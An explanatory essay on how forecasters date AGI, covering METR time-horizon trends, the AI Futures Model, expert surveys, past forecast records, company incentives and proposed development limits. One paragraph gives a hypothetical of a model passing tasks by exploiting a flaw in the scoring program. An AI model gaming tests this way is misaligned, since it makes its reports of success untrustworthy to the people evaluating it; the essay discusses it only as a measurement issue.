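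Legg's definition allows any kind of artificial agent, and the AI Impacts question allows any kind of machine. A forecaster could therefore give a high probability because they expect better language models, combined systems or a new design. Hassabis expects large models to be part of AGI but thought in April there was an even chance it would need one or two more big innovations. Karpathy's reasons relate more directly to the dispute over combined systems. He said that agents lacked continual learning, could not use computers well and did not handle enough kinds of input. Computer use has improved greatly since then, but released models still don't retain what they learn on the job.

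The survey that sceptics cite most often was published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About 76% of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not settle whether language models combined with other components could produce it, because the question was only about scaling. Someone who expects AGI to come from adding proof checkers, world models and better memory to language models could have given the same answer as someone who thinks language models are a dead end. The respondents also answered before most of the results from 2026.

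### How forecasters get a date

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend, and most forecasters do this at some point. The AI Futures Project extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI leads, which gave late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. A trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. The similarity of these dates is only somewhat reassuring, because the figures for automation and speedup come from companies or their employees.

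In August the project had described a way to forecast when AI will automate coding. If AI makes engineers u times as productive, the forecaster assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Engineers who are twice as productive today would be three times as productive after one doubling, five times after two and nine times after three. The forecaster also has to decide how large the gain must be before a company no longer needs its engineers, because the trend doesn't determine that threshold.

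The AI Futures Model calculates how automation speeds up research and how faster research produces better automation. Nobody knows how strong each effect is, so the software runs the model thousands of times with different possible values. After METR's report, the model's developers kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In half of those, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May, that date moved later.

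Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it kept only runs that were very unlikely under the model. If a weather model gives a 4% chance of a storm and the storm comes, the meteorologist should also ask whether the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model but reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they didn't expect any that would change the main result.

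Pooling many opinions in a survey helps when people have different information and make different mistakes. It helps less when most of them have never studied the question. Hassabis, Legg and Marcus rely mainly on their own judgement. They can consider things that don't show up in trends, such as a promising experiment in their own laboratory, but nobody else can check how much weight they give to each.

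### From 16 hours to a working year

The best-known trend is the time horizon, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches H hours after

d × log₂(H/h) months.

Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours when METR evaluated it in March 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working year in July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would get there in April 2030.

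METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new set, GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 gives nearly the same dates as before. The dates change much more if the calculation uses a higher standard of success, or work at an AI company instead of METR's tests.

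| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks, 50% success: 16 hours, March 2026 | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| METR tasks, 50% success: 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| METR tasks, 80% success: 4 hours, March 2026 | 9.0 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| OpenAI's research, 50% success: about 3 hours, October 2026 | 9.4 | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |
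| OpenAI's research, 80% success: 16 minutes, October 2026 | 12.9 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

The fourth row is a rough calculation from figures that OpenAI published in November. Between March and October, its agents' success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, success was 11 points lower on the longer tasks, which take twice as long. If each doubling of task length lowers success by 11 points, gains of 23 and 22 points mean that the horizon doubled about twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. On this evidence, the four-month column is the better guide to real research at 50% success. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

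The last row uses Naam's estimate, which already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His equivalent figure for Google is about nine minutes. METR-style projections for the best current models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because growth is exponential, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap at that higher standard is widening.

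Even the earliest date in the table is not a forecast of superhuman general intelligence. A model with a one-year horizon could do a year-long software project half the time, but that does not show that it could judge a parking space or a client's mood. Lifland and colleagues wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate even coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

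### Reasons to distrust the trend

In January, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on 5 of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, according to a METR note from March 2026. With so few long tasks, the results were imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which changes the forecast date by over a year. The tasks METR added in November are longer, but their lengths are also partly estimates.

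The choice of curve matters less, because METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which delays the date by only two or three months if the horizon doubles every four months. A deeper problem is that equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were not much harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Some of the early growth in horizons may therefore have required little improvement in ability, since going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

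How researchers score cheating can also change a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 properly, passes 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if researchers count the cheating as success, 40% if they count it as failure, and 50% (40 out of 80) if they leave those attempts out. Depending on that choice, the model's horizon could be above, below or at the length of these tasks.

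The most serious objection is that METR's main tasks are tidier than most work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for less tidy tasks as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve OpenAI's models to users.

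Progress could also be faster than the trend implies. Both columns of the table assume a constant doubling time, but if AI speeds up research, each doubling should take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, seven doublings would take about 21 months instead of 28, and the one-year horizon would arrive around the end of 2027. This is how the AI Futures Project can get dates in 2027 from the same kind of evidence that others use to get 2030.

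### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by decades at least. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. No system fit that description by the deadline, although Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived.

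Forecasts of specific test results, by contrast, have often underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

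Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

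*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a mixed record. It predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software by the summer of 2025, but the best score was about 75%, according to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread. It also predicted that AI would by now be doing software tasks that take people months, but METR's figure is about a week. Yet Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months from now. These claims are compatible because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to finish a month's work alone.

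The forecasters have said that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Those medians have moved a lot. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). By November he expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but one that moves by two years in eleven months could easily move again.

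This record suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate progress on tasks with clear scores and overestimate how soon that progress will have wider effects. The sample is small, though, and it is selective because people remember striking failures better than dull successes. Legg's forecast hasn't failed or succeeded yet, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 65% was the right probability.

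### Who benefits from an early date

Hassabis and Amodei know more than most outsiders about what unreleased models can do. They also run or have run companies that need investors and staff, and predicting an early date helps attract both. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that METR's researchers examined Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI seriously.

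Warnings can also benefit the company that issues them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, shares many of OpenAI's stated concerns but told the BBC that its warnings could look like self-interested hype unless it explained the concrete reasons for them, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Anthropic's redactions raise the same suspicion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a plausible reason for them, that the details would show competitors how to go faster, but withholding those details is also commercially convenient for Anthropic.

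Independent forecasters have fewer financial interests. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Mother Jones points out that the people most alarmed by AI form a small community. Many of them changed their forecasts in November because of the same METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

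### What could delay the date

Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth of computing power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would still be possible by 2030, with electricity the tighter limit. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

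The effect of a shortage of computing power depends on when it comes. Suppose that half of the growth in time horizons comes from more computing power and half from better methods, and computing power stops growing at the end of 2027. In the first calculation above, with four-month doublings, the horizon would have doubled about five times by then. The remaining doublings would take eight months each, which would move the one-year horizon from mid-2028 to early 2029. The delay would probably be longer in practice, since researchers need computing power to find better methods.

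Companies and governments could also deliberately slow AI development, and the AI Futures Project's dates explicitly assume that they won't. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through international regulation. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers agree on limits and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, but he warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of limits.

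He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain value. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its models over time.

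Perplexity would be a useful measure of the language model but a poor measure of a combined system. A company could stay within the perplexity limit and still give its model a better harness, a proof checker or thousands of copies of itself to work with. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness that didn't affect its perplexity. Pachocki's proposal also mentions other measurements, and if the supporters of combined systems are right, the delay would depend mainly on those.
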